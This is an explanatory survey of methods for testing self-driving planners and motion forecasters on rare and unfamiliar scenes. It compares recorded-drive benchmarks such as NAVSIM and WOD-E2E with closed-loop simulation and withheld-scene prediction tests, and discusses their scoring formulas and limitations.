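# Testing autonomous driving planners on rare and unfamiliar scenes: simulators, recorded-drive benchmarks and what they prove about safety

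## Driving planners, unfamiliar scenes and the two ways to test

A driving planner is the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. It sits between perception, which locates the road and other road users, and control, which works the steering and pedals. Most traffic is routine, and engineers can test a planner on it by driving. Rare scenes are harder to test because waiting for a fallen load or an unfamiliar street layout to turn up on a public road takes a long time and puts people at risk. Researchers and developers therefore also test planners in simulators and on recordings of real drives. How well the results support a claim that the car is safe depends largely on whether the test includes the unfamiliar scene and whether the planner's errors affect what happens next in the test.

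### What a planner receives and produces

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) compared sixteen hand-written planners with a learned one. The hand-written planners receive the detected road users, six-second forecasts of their movements, and a bird's-eye mask of the drivable area. They also receive a navigation command (left, right or straight) and the speed, acceleration and turning rate of the ego vehicle, which is the car the planner controls. They return six waypoints half a second apart, so each plan covers three seconds. A controller converts the waypoints into steering and acceleration, and the cycle repeats with fresh inputs. Some planners skip the waypoints and output steering and throttle directly.

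In a rule-based planner, engineers write the decision procedure by hand. Look's planners combine a path source, which sets the route, with a trajectory method, which sets the speed along it. One path source, the search method A*, lays a grid of half-metre cells over the road, blocks the cells too close to a parked car and searches for the lowest-cost route through the rest. The trajectory method compares the ego vehicle's planned position at each moment with the forecast position of every other road user at that moment. An engineer can trace a bad decision to a particular cost or threshold, but somebody also has to tune those costs, and rare situations make that hard.

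Planners trained to imitate human driving learn from recordings instead. Training adjusts a neural network until its outputs are, on average, as close as possible to what the human driver did at each recorded moment. Recordings are plentiful, and nobody has to define good driving. However, closeness to the human path doesn't capture every difference in driving quality. As Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, two paths can be equally far from the human one while only one of them involves needless hard braking.

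In reinforcement learning, the planner learns from rewards instead of human examples. It drives in a simulator and is rewarded for things like progress, comfort and avoiding collisions, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Because the planner drives during training, it practises recovering from its own errors. The method needs a lot of simulation, and the planner drives badly if the reward is poorly designed. Some methods combine rewards with human examples. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network by reinforcement learning, but its reward measures how closely the car matches a recorded human driver's position and speed.

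An end-to-end planner is one trained system that turns sensor data into a driving plan. UniAD, the learned system in Look's comparison, is an example. A modular system has separate components for perception, prediction and planning, which pass their results along. Atasever, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Self-driving cars* that errors accumulate from module to module in a modular system, whereas an end-to-end system is harder to interpret and tune.

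A test of an end-to-end planner has to supply realistic sensor data. A privileged planner gets exact object positions from the simulator, so it needs only a map and moving boxes in place of detailed objects, but its score doesn't measure perception.

### Scene shift and state drift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a planner was trained on and those it encounters in testing or use. It has two sources, which require different remedies.

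Scene shift comes from changes in the world, whether in roads, objects, weather or the behaviour of other road users. For example, a planner trained on wide North American streets might have to turn right in Munich through a stream of pedestrians and cyclists. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind of shift from drone recordings of four German cities and San Francisco, for planners trained on drives from three other American cities and Singapore.

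State drift, by contrast, can happen on a familiar road, because the planner causes it. Suppose a planner steers slightly to the right of the lane's centre. Human drivers in its training data were seldom there, so the data contain few examples of steering back. The planner's next decision is a little worse, and the deviation grows until the car leaves the road. Some researchers measure this weakness by adding noise to the steering and acceleration commands.

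Recordings from more cities reduce scene shift, but they do much less to reduce state drift if every new recording shows a competent human driving in the middle of the lane. Scene shift and state drift can also combine, as when an unfamiliar object causes the first error and state drift enlarges it.

### Why small errors can compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* how badly an imitation-trained planner can do in the worst case. Suppose the planner makes T decisions in a row and, in situations that a human expert's driving produces, picks a different action from the expert with probability e. Each step has a harm score between 0 (no harm) and 1 (as bad as a step can be).

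Until its first mistake, the planner is in situations like those in its training data, so the chance that it makes its first mistake on any given step is at most e. After that mistake, there is no guarantee from the training data, and in the worst case each of the remaining steps, at most T, has the maximum cost of 1. The chance of a first mistake at a given step therefore adds at most e × T to the expected cost. The first mistake can happen on any of T steps, so the total is at most eT².

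If training covers the planner's own mistakes, e is its error rate in the situations that its own driving produces. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proved that the extra cost is then at most u × eT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, as after drifting twenty centimetres in an empty lane, u is a small constant and the cost grows in proportion to eT. The expert can't recover from hitting a van, and in the worst case u is as large as T and the advantage of this training disappears.

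For a 15-second drive with 10 decisions a second, T is 150. If e is 0.001, the expected cost in the favourable case is eT, or 0.15 of one wholly bad step. In the unfavourable case it can reach eT², or 22.5 such steps, which take up 2.25 of the 15 seconds. Doubling the drive to 30 seconds doubles the first figure to 0.3 and quadruples the second to 90.

These numbers are upper bounds rather than forecasts. Even in the worst case, a constant error rate gives about 11 bad steps instead of 22.5, because a first mistake late in the drive leaves less time for more bad steps. The textbook chapter *An Invitation to Imitation*, in *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, also advises reading T as the time over which one mistake can propagate, rather than the length of the drive. If every error fades within a second, the bound for the 15-second drive drops to roughly 1.5 bad steps.

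Later theory has found both better and worse bounds. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that imitation from recordings alone can keep error growth proportional to T. Their result requires a particular training loss, an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a model able to represent that expert. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, found that when actions are continuous, like a steering angle, a simple imitator's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that damps disturbances by itself. Expert data that spread widely enough over the possible situations avoid the problem. Continuous actions also make e awkward to define for driving, since a planner's steering angle almost never equals the human's exactly.

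Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a training method called DAgger. The learner drives, an expert records the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. In a car-racing game, according to *An Invitation to Imitation*, ordinary imitation led to three or four failures per lap, and DAgger cut that to nearly zero with the same number of expert examples.

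This remedy can't be used in its original form with recorded drives, because the human driver is no longer there to ask. The DriveMLP reward avoids this problem. Canevaro and colleagues trained one network design twice, once by plain imitation and once in the simulator, and tested both versions on nuPlan, a benchmark that puts planners into recorded city traffic and scores them from 0 to 100. The imitation version scored 53.64, and the simulator version scored 90.38. The gap is a fair measure of what plain imitation lacks, but not of imitation in general, because Flow Planner, a larger planner trained by imitation, scored 90.43 in the same test.

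### One parked van, two tests

An invented scene illustrates the difference between the two ways of testing. A van is stopped at the right-hand kerb. In the recording, the human driver moved left early enough to pass it with a metre to spare. The planner under test moves left too late, and its path clears the van by ten centimetres.

In an open-loop test, the planner receives the sensor data recorded three seconds before the van and returns its six waypoints. The test compares these with the human driver's recorded positions. If the plan is 0.1 metres off after one second, 0.6 after two and 0.9 after three, the average of these distances, called the displacement error, is 0.53 metres. That looks good, since the best of Look's planners averaged 0.735 metres by the same measure on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. But a plan that strayed just as far to the left, away from the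 van, would also get 0.53.

Many open-loop tests also check whether the planned path overlaps an obstacle. A plan that misses the obstacle by ten centimetres passes. The result can depend on how the test represents the car's shape. Look's best open-loop planner collided more often than UniAD's planner when the test used a coarse, axis-aligned box (0.75% against 0.28%), but less often when it used the car's true outline (0.14% against 0.53%).

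Regardless of what the planner proposed, the next input from the recording then shows the street from the human driver's position, a metre clear of the van, so the planner never has to drive out of the tight spot its own plan would have led it into.

A closed-loop test can begin at the same moment. The simulator carries out the plan for a short time, often a tenth of a second, moves the ego vehicle and generates inputs from its new position. The car is now slightly to the right of the human's line. A second later it may be at an angle to the van that hardly occurs in the training data. A planner that has practised recovering steers left or brakes. Another turns late again, loses the ten centimetres of clearance and collides. The open-loop test could not reveal this collision, because it resets the car before state drift can build up.

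Look ran a version of this scene on HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives, renders camera images from them and inserts extra cars. UniAD's planner hit a standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios. The best hand-written planner, using the same UniAD perception, hit it in 13. The two had fairly similar displacement errors on recorded drives, at 0.947 and 0.871 metres. The comparison covers only one end-to-end system, and others may have stronger planners.

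Closed-loop testing also has a drawback, because the planner's later inputs come from a simulator, which may get the images, the car's movements or the other drivers' behavior wrong. In open-loop testing, the planner works from real sensor data throughout.

### Replayed and reactive traffic

The simplest closed-loop tests use replayed traffic, in which every other road user follows its recorded track no matter what the ego vehicle does. Suppose the van scene also includes a car behind the ego vehicle. If the planner stops behind the van and sets off later than the human did, that car drives into the ego vehicle. *Lao Siji* (2026), a paper that adapts the driver-assistance software openpilot to closed-loop driving, reports collisions of this type.

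Reactive traffic responds to the ego vehicle. In nuPlan, the simulated cars use the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed from its distance to the vehicle ahead and the difference in their speeds, so a car behind the ego vehicle brakes if it gets too close. But the simulated cars don't drive exactly as humans do, and the recorded drivers were responding to the real traffic around them. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro and colleagues replayed the human drivers' recorded paths on a standard nuPlan test set. The paths scored 96.39 with replayed traffic and 82.02 with reactive traffic.

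The choice of traffic model affects some planners more than others. In the DriveMLP experiments, the score of the network trained by plain imitation fell from 53.64 with replayed traffic to 32.36 with reactive traffic, while the score of the network trained in the simulator fell from 90.38 to 86.51. A closed-loop score therefore means little unless it is reported with the traffic model. In simulators built from a car's recordings, the ego vehicle can also leave the recorded path and enter places that the recording car's sensors could not reach, and a pedestrian who stood there is missing from the simulation.

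People who build and judge planners disagree about which evidence should count most. Some score plans on recorded drives. Others let the planner drive in a synthetic world, or simulate traffic and scenery from real data. Still others use simulation to estimate crash rates, or rely on road records and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

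## The case for scoring plans on recorded drives

Open-loop tests are attractive mainly because they use real sensor data. They also take less computing time. A closed-loop simulator that runs a camera-based planner for 15 seconds at ten decisions a second has to render 150 sets of images, whereas an open-loop test reads one recorded set and collects one plan. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) say that closed-loop testing in CARLA, a synthetic driving simulator, takes hours per model and that open-loop testing is orders of magnitude faster.

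Open-loop results also repeat exactly. A deterministic planner gets the same score every time it runs on *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024), now a standard open-loop benchmark, while CARLA scores vary from run to run.

Scoring a recorded scene takes little computation, so a benchmark can hold thousands of them. NAVSIM's public test set has about 12,000 scenes, while Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, has 220 routes. If a planner fails 1% of the time, the measured rate would usually be within 0.2 percentage points of the true rate with 12,000 independent scenes, but only within about 1.3 points with 220, a margin larger than the rate itself. Many recorded scenes come from the same drives, so the real advantage is smaller, but finding rare failures still requires a large sample.

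### Distance from the human path

The displacement error in the parked-van example, 0.53 metres, was an average over the whole plan. Researchers call this the average displacement error (ADE). They also use the final displacement error (FDE), which is the error at the plan's last moment and was 0.9 metres in that example.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. The human driver in the recording kept going, and was 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres further on after one, two, three and four seconds. A careful planner brakes to let the pedestrian cross, so it is at 9, 16, 21 and 24 metres at those times. Its errors are 1, 4, 9 and 16 metres, which gives an average displacement error (ADE) of 7.5 metres and a final displacement error (FDE) of 16 metres. A careless planner keeps the human's speed but drifts another 20 centimetres to the right each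 second and clips a parked car. Its errors are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 metres, so its FDE is 0.8 metres and its ADE is 0.5 metres, fifteen times lower than the careful planner's.

Best-of-k versions reduce the penalty for choosing a different but reasonable manoeuvre. The planner submits k paths, and only the smallest error counts. If one planner submitted both of the paths above, its best-of-2 ADE would be 0.5 and its best-of-2 FDE 0.8. Best-of-k scoring makes sense for predicting other road users, who might do any of several things. It is less useful for planning, because a car can follow only one path and the score doesn't depend on which one the planner would have picked.

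The same idea is common in training. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera-based planner that proposes 64 paths for each scene. During training, only the proposal closest to the human's path counts towards the distance error, and a separate part of the network learns to rank all 64.

Displacement scores on nuScenes, the set of recorded drives on which Look compared his planners with UniAD, have other weaknesses. According to Dauner and colleagues, about three quarters of its scenes are simple straight driving, and a planner can do well on them using only the car's own motion. Many planners also received a left, right or straight command that researchers had derived from where the human driver ended up, which reveals part of the answer. Research groups also averaged the errors over time in different ways, so their published numbers aren't always comparable.

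### How NAVSIM selects scenes and scores a plan

NAVSIM keeps the recorded sensor data but replaces the distance measure with a short simulation. Its scenes come from OpenScene, a 120-hour version of the nuPlan recordings with two frames a second. Most of that driving is easy. A planner that just holds its speed and heading scores 79 out of 100 on it, compared with 91 for the human drivers.

The NAVSIM team therefore removed every scene where the dummy scored above 80. They also removed every scene where the human scored below 80, because those low scores often came from labelling errors, such as a misplaced box around another car. This left about 103,000 scenes for training and 12,000 for testing. On the test scenes, the dummy scores 21 and the human drivers score 95.

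In each NAVSIM scene, the planner can use images from eight cameras, a laser scan, 1.5 seconds of history, and the car's speed and acceleration. It also gets a direction command, taken from the lane map instead of the human driver's path. The planner returns one plan for the next four seconds and receives no further input. A controller then steers a simple model of the car along the plan in 0.1-second steps, so the test scores a movement that a car could physically make. Meanwhile, other traffic moves as it did in the recording.

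The PDM Score (PDMS) for the scene is:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

The same team defines the terms in the *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*.

| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| NC (no at-fault collision) | Whether the ego vehicle hits something stationary, hits anything with its front, or has a side collision while in an intersection or across more than one lane | 1 for no such collision, 0.5 for one with a static object such as a traffic cone, otherwise 0 |
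| DAC (drivable area compliance) | Whether every corner of the car stays within lanes, intersections and parking areas | 1 or 0 |
| TTC (time to collision) | How soon the car would hit something if it held its current speed and heading, checked throughout the four seconds | 1 if always more than 0.9 seconds, otherwise 0 |
| C (comfort) | Whether acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within limits based on human driving | 1 or 0 |
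| EP (ego progress) | Distance along the route, divided by the distance that PDM-Closed, a rule-based privileged planner, could safely cover | 0 to 1 |

NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score, so a planner can't make up for a crash with comfort or speed. The benchmark averages the result over all scenes and usually reports it out of 100.

Three invented plans for a right turn show the effect. A good plan turns cleanly and covers 90% of the distance that PDM-Closed could, so it scores (5 + 2 + 4.5)/12, or 95.8 out of 100. A cautious plan creeps round the corner and covers only 20% of that distance, so it scores (5 + 2 + 1)/12, or 66.7. A third plan is the same as the good one except that one corner of the car crosses the kerb, which makes its DAC 0 and therefore its whole score 0.

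PDMS also reverses the ranking of the two plans in the waiting-pedestrian scene. Assuming PDM-Closed could have covered 40 metres, the careful plan has an EP of 0.6 and scores 83.3. The careless plan hits a parked car and scores 0.

Under the formula, a car that starts at rest and never moves can still score 58.3. Sideways clearance doesn't count, so a plan that runs parallel to the parked van, ten centimetres away, gets full marks for NC and TTC.

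### From the 2024 competition to near-human scores

The NAVSIM team ran a public competition from March to May 2024, using recordings whose labels they kept private. They received 463 entries from 143 teams. The winner, Hydra-MDP, scored 92.7, five points ahead of the runner-up. It generated many candidate paths, predicted the sub-scores of each, and chose one by combining those predictions with a measure of similarity to human driving.

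The benchmark also showed that planners that took far more computation to train had little advantage over a simple one. On the public test set, TransFuser, which trains in a day on one graphics processor, scored 84.0. PARA-Drive got the same score after about three days of training on 80 processors.

Since then, planners have almost caught up with the human drivers on this measure. In the comparison that Sun and colleagues published in November 2026, GGDriver scores 94.2, the human drivers score 94.8, and two other planners score at least 93.5. Some of the terms have almost no room left for improvement. Wang and colleagues compared eight planners and found that all of them scored at least 99.9 for comfort, and that increases in NC above about 98 did little to separate good planners from weaker ones. GGDriver makes more progress than the human drivers did, with an EP of 91.5 against 87.5.

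GGDriver's total score does not show that it is nearly as safe as a person in these scenes, because its extra progress offsets much of what it loses for collisions and leaving the road. Its NC of 98.9 and DAC of 99.0 mean that, over 12,000 scenes, it has at-fault collisions in at least 130 or so and leaves the road in about 120, all within four seconds of driving. The human drivers lose points almost entirely on progress. The selection of scenes guarantees their perfect scores for collisions, road boundaries and time to collision, because a human failure on any of these terms brings the score below 80 and removes the scene.

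Developers also train planners on the score itself. The part of GGDriver that ranks the 64 paths learns from PDMS sub-scores, which the benchmark's code calculates for the training scenes. Yang and colleagues describe other methods that use PDMS directly as a reward. Training on the score is reasonable to the extent that PDMS describes good driving, but a planner trained this way can also learn to exploit what the formula omits, and this won't be visible in its score. Yang and colleagues also list benchmark saturation among the main difficulties in evaluating such planners, though a harder second version of NAVSIM leaves more room for improvement.

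### Waymo's rare scenes and human raters

NAVSIM's filter selects scenes in which the car has to do something other than keep going as it was, including many ordinary turns. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) built *WOD-E2E*, a dataset of much rarer situations, from the driving logs of the robotaxi company Waymo. They found candidates by combining hand-written rules with searches by Gemini, a general-purpose AI model, and sorted them into eleven categories, including construction zones, cyclists, emergency vehicles, and animals or debris on the road.

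In a trial on 6.39 million miles of logs, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then accepted about 30% of what it found, which reduced the share to 0.03%. The challenge page, Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives 0.003%, but the mileage in the paper supports 0.03%.

The dataset contains 4,021 segments, of which 2,037 are for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. For each test segment, the planner gets up to 12 seconds of camera images, the car's recent movements and a direction command. It then plans the next five seconds.

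Xu and colleagues argue that PDMS doesn't suit scenes like these. It requires a labelled position for every obstacle, and nobody can draw a sensible box around a flock of birds. It also scores a car 0 if it puts a wheel off the road to avoid a crash. So they asked trained raters to judge possible paths.

The raters first find the earliest moment when the critical event is visible. A motion-prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths from that moment, and software narrows them to a varied set, usually fewer than twelve. The raters choose three, at least one of which must be appropriate driving. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct two points for a violation of safety or traffic law, or for a slow reaction, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They can deduct more when several faults occur together. The best path in every scene has at least 6 points.

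The rater feedback score (RFS) compares the planner's path with these three paths at three and five seconds. Around each rated path is a trust region. At speeds of 11 metres per second or more, it extends 1 metre to either side and 4 metres forwards and backwards at the three-second mark, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at five seconds. At lower speeds it shrinks, to as little as half that size. A plan inside the region gets the path's full rating, s. Outside it, the score is:

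s × 0.1^(r − 1)

Here r is the planner's error divided by the permitted error, in whichever of the two directions gives the larger ratio. The test keeps the best result from the three paths, averages the values at three and five seconds, and raises any score below 4 to 4. The final result is the average over the eleven categories.

Suppose a fast-moving car is 1.2 metres to the left of a path rated 10 at three seconds, and 1.5 metres to the left at five seconds. The first error is 1.2 times its limit, so that point scores 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3. The second error is within its limit, so that point scores 10. If neither of the other two paths gives a higher score, the RFS is about 8.2.

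That is close to the best average so far. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reported 8.135 on the hidden test set in October 2026, up from the previous record of 8.079 by *DriveMA* (2026). The system uses Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans, and adds a small controller that adjusts how strongly the written reasoning influences the path. GGDriver, which has no language model, scored 8.110 a month later. Progress has been slow. The best of the 2025 results that Xu and colleagues reported was already 7.986. Waymo isn't holding a formal contest in 2026, but its leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page.

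It is difficult to tell from an RFS of 8.1 how safe a planner is. Under the scoring rules, a path with a single safety violation can still score 8. The minimum score of 4 also hides how bad the worst plans are. A planner that scores 8 in every scene has the same average as one that scores 9 in four scenes out of five and 4 in the fifth, where it turns the wrong way. Results by category help a little. The smaller DriveMA model scored 8.060 overall but only 7.251 on the "Spotlight" scenes, which Waymo selected by hand for their difficulty.

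Xu and colleagues defend RFS by showing that it rises when they improve a planner. Their baseline's score rose from 7.14 to 7.22 after training on the rare scenes, then to 7.30 with more cameras and 7.39 when it sampled several plans. RFS was only mildly related to ADE among 19 leaderboard entries, so the ratings add information that distance misses. A 2026 supplement to *WOD-E2E* also reports that the path with the best RFS was also the best by closed-loop measures in 82% of cases, against 51% for ADE, although the simulated car in that experiment followed fixed paths and made no decisions.

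### What one plan per scene leaves out

Neither benchmark lets the planner make a second decision, so neither can measure state drift or recovery from it. NAVSIM's replayed traffic also can't slow down to let the car merge, so a merge that would work on a real road can count as a collision.

Some omissions are particular to NAVSIM. Most rear-end collisions into the ego vehicle don't count, so the score rarely penalises a planner for braking without checking behind it. The score ignores traffic lights and stop signs. Dauner and colleagues tried to include traffic lights, but errors in the recorded light states made human drivers appear to run red lights. The selection of scenes also excludes some unusual situations that would be useful for testing. If a human driver rightly mounted a kerb to avoid a crash, the human scores 0 and the scene is removed.

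The developers of both benchmarks acknowledge the main limitation. Dauner and colleagues cite earlier work in which a four-second horizon was enough for closed-loop planning, and their own finding that PDMS tracks closed-loop scores better than displacement error does. But they write that a high PDMS doesn't always mean good closed-loop driving, and they strongly encourage developers to test in simulators such as CARLA as well. Xu and colleagues say they chose an open-loop test because realistic sensor simulation was too expensive, and suggest that others could use their rare scenes to test how well high-fidelity simulators generalise.

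## The case for prediction tests with withheld cities, weather and scenario types

NAVSIM and WOD-E2E select demanding scenes, but a demanding scene can still resemble thousands in a planner's training data. To measure the effect of unfamiliarity, researchers need to know what the training data lacked. One way is to withhold a city, a type of weather, a road shape or a kind of interaction from training, then compare errors on familiar and withheld scenes. Much of this work concerns forecasting where other road users will go.

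### Why forecasting has its own tests

A car needs time to slow down or change lanes, so its planner has to act on where other road users will be in a few seconds. In a modular system, engineers can test the forecasting component without the planner. Recordings also supply many actual paths to check forecasts against. The training part of Shifts, an early benchmark of this kind, has 388,406 scenes and about 5.6 million complete vehicle paths to predict, or more than 14 per scene.

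Open-loop scoring suits forecasting better than planning, because a forecast of a cyclist's path doesn't affect the cyclist. Forecasters usually submit five or six paths with a probability for each, and most tests score the paths by best-of-k displacement errors.

### Shifts: from dry Moscow to Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor

In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) released 600,000 ten-second scenes recorded by self-driving cars from the Russian company Yandex. The forecaster receives a detailed map and five seconds of movement, and predicts where vehicles will go in the next five seconds.

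In the standard split, all the training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather. The final test has 26,865 more scenes from dry Moscow and 9,939 from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, some with rain, sleet or snow. The shifted scenes for use during development come from three other places, Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin. Every scene has a season tag, so researchers could also withhold winter, but the standard split doesn't. The split also leaves out wet days in Moscow, so researchers can't use it to measure how much bad weather harms predictions in a familiar city.

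The baselines use Robust Imitative Planning, a method first tested on CARNOVEL, a simulator benchmark of unfamiliar road layouts. It trains several copies of a network from different random starting points. Each copy generates ten paths, and every copy scores all the paths by how likely a real driver would be to take them. The method averages each path's scores and keeps the five best. If even those score low, it reports high uncertainty.

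Malinin and colleagues tested two network types, behavioural cloning (BC) and a deep imitative model (DIM). With five copies of each network, best-of-5 ADE was higher in the withheld cities than in Moscow, rising 31% for BC (from 0.777 to 1.014 metres) and 26% for DIM (from 0.728 to 0.918 metres). In the three development locations, the increases were 16% for BC and 9% for DIM, so the result depends heavily on which places a team withholds.

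### A retention curve with five forecasts

Because no training set covers every situation, Malinin and colleagues want forecasting models to signal when they are unreliable, so that the car can slow down or request help from a remote operator. They test this with an error-retention curve. They replace forecasts with the recorded answers one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, as if a perfect human had stepped in, and recalculate the average error after each replacement. If the most uncertain forecasts also have the largest errors, the average falls quickly.

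Suppose five forecasts, listed from most to least uncertain, have errors of 0.9, 3.0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2 metres. The average error is 1 metre. Replacing the first forecast with a perfect one leaves 4.1 metres of error across the five, an average of 0.82. Replacing the second as well, which has the largest error, cuts the average to 0.22.

| Forecasts kept | Average error, model's ranking (m) | Best possible ranking (m) | Random ranking, on average (m) |
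|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.344 | 0.256 | 0.500 |

A smaller area is better, and this model's area is about two thirds of the way from that of a random ranking to that of the best possible one. But the area also depends on accuracy. A second model with errors half as large and a random ranking would have an area of 0.25 on average, which is better than the first model's, even though its ranking would not show which predictions are reliable.

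Malinin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add a second curve, which is based on a limit for acceptable error. With a limit of 1 metre, four of the five forecasts are acceptable. If the model keeps its three most certain forecasts, all of them are acceptable (100%), but they include only three of the four acceptable forecasts (75%). The F1 score, which combines these two rates, is 0.86. The curve plots F1 against the share of forecasts kept.

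On the full Shifts test set, DIM forecast better than BC on an error measure based on the probability each model gave to the recorded path (56.7 against 65.2, where lower is better). But BC had the smaller area under the retention curve (10.6 against 15.2), so its uncertainty was the better guide to its errors, which average error did not show.

Neither network's uncertainty scores did much better than chance at distinguishing unfamiliar places from Moscow. When a scene from each was compared, the unfamiliar one received the higher score only 51% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Malinin and colleagues suggest that forecasts may be uncertain everywhere, since a driver's intentions at a junction are as hard to know in Moscow as in Tel Aviv.

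*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) raised this figure to 71.0%. It trains an add-on network to predict the second half of a vehicle's observed path from the first half. The car already has both halves, so it can check the prediction immediately. The warning signal is how strongly the prediction error would push the network to change its internal values. The size of the error alone was almost useless, at 51%. Even the better signal puts 29% of pairs in the wrong order, which would mean many false alarms or missed warnings on the road.

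### SafeShift: withholding the riskiest scenes

A new city isn't always more dangerous. For example, a quiet street in Tel Aviv may be easier than a junction in Moscow. In *SafeShift*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) instead scored about 170,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset for safety relevance and withheld the highest-scoring 20%.

Their score combines signs of abrupt or unusual driving, such as hard acceleration, with signs of conflict, such as a short time to collision. These signs alone would miss a driver who brakes early for a cyclist and never comes close. The team therefore also scores what would have happened if a road user had continued along the lane at constant speed, as a distracted driver might, while everyone else moved as recorded, and uses the higher of the two scores.

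MTR, then the leading forecaster on Waymo's leaderboard, had almost the same average displacement error (ADE) on familiar and withheld scenes, at 0.72 and 0.74 metres. But on the withheld scenes, its forecast paths hit other road users' recorded paths more than twice as often, with 0.100 collisions per forecast against 0.044. Some of this increase comes from the scenes, because even the recorded paths register more collisions in the withheld set (0.017 against 0.005). After subtracting those, the rate still rises from 0.039 to 0.083.

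SafeShift's withheld scenes are both less familiar and more difficult, so either could explain the increase. In *LongComp*, Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) tried to separate the two. They grouped situations by the forecast road user's own movement and surroundings, and by its interaction with others. One test used new combinations of familiar groups, and the other included groups that were entirely absent from training. For a simple extrapolation method, both sets of withheld scenes were about 20% harder than the familiar ones, but MTR's average error rose by 5.0% in the first test and 14.7% in the second. Because the two sets were roughly equal in difficulty, unfamiliarity is the most likely reason for the difference.

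### ControlledShifts: one dataset, three kinds of shift

*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) splits the design of such a benchmark into two choices. The first is a characterisation function, which describes each scene, for example with a safety score. The second is a splitting function, which uses those descriptions to select the scenes to withhold. Researchers can change one without the other, for instance by keeping the safety score but withholding the top 5% of scenes instead of the top 15%.

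The team applied this method to about 45,000 Waymo scenes and withheld roughly 15% of them in each of three ways. The safety split adapts SafeShift's score to the ego vehicle's point of view. The background split uses human labels of which road users affect the ego vehicle's behaviour. It withholds the scenes with the largest number of irrelevant road users and deletes those road users before testing. Ideally, this leaves the forecast for the ego vehicle unchanged.

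For the road-shape split, software converts each map into a network of connected lanes, summarises its structure in numbers, and groups similar maps. The team withheld the most distinct groups. These turned out to be simpler than the training roads, with mostly long, straight corridors and few crossings.

The results below are changes in best-of-6 FDE from familiar to withheld scenes. The naive forecaster uses only the past path of the vehicle it is forecasting, without the map or other road users.

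| Forecaster | Random split | Background road users | Safety relevance | Road shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | −0.7% | +27.4% | +21.2% | +36.6% |
| SceneTransformer | +1.3% | +23.2% | +8.1% | +17.5% |
| Wayformer | +0.9% | +21.3% | +11.5% | +8.0% |
| MTR | +0.2% | +21.3% | +10.6% | +7.6% |
| Naive | +1.2% | +12.3% | +3.0% | −4.6% |

The road-shape column is the best evidence that unfamiliarity itself worsens performance. The withheld roads were slightly easier for the naive forecaster, but all four stronger models did worse on them. In the background split, deleting other road users can't affect the naive forecaster, because it doesn't use them as input. Its 12.3% increase therefore suggests that the withheld scenes were already harder, and that this explains part of the other models' increase too. As in SafeShift, the safety split affected collisions more than distance, with the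 four stronger models' collision rates rising by 21% to 45%.

Navarro and colleagues combine the results into two scores. Quality compares a model's errors with the naive forecaster's, and stability compares them with the same model's errors under a random split. Both scores average familiar and withheld scenes together, which can hide a decline. Wayformer's stability on the safety split is 1.033, nominally better than with no shift, although its FDE rose by 11.5% and its collision rate by 27%. Its low errors on the easier familiar scenes offset the increase. They also trained each model only once per split, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

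These benchmarks let researchers choose the shift and test models on real behaviour. Stoler and colleagues argue in SafeShift that this avoids both unrealistic simulation and dangerous road tests. Re-splitting one dataset also keeps the sensors, labels and file format the same. The random split shows how much errors vary without a deliberate shift, and for the four stronger models it changes final displacement error (FDE) by at most 1.3%.

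### Recordings from the same fleet

The withheld scenes still come from the same fleet as the training scenes, with the same sensors and labelling methods, and they exclude anything the fleet never recorded. Yandex removed scenes where tracked vehicles appeared to collide, because this usually indicated a tracking fault, but the filter would probably remove a real crash too. The top 15% of scenes by safety relevance are also common compared with the situations in WOD-E2E, which made up about 0.03% of the miles searched.

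Malinin and colleagues have a good reply on cities. Companies concentrate their cars in a few places and then expand, so moving the same fleet to a new city is exactly the shift they face. Navarro and colleagues accept that their three splits don't cover every shift, and say others could add geographic transfer using the same method.

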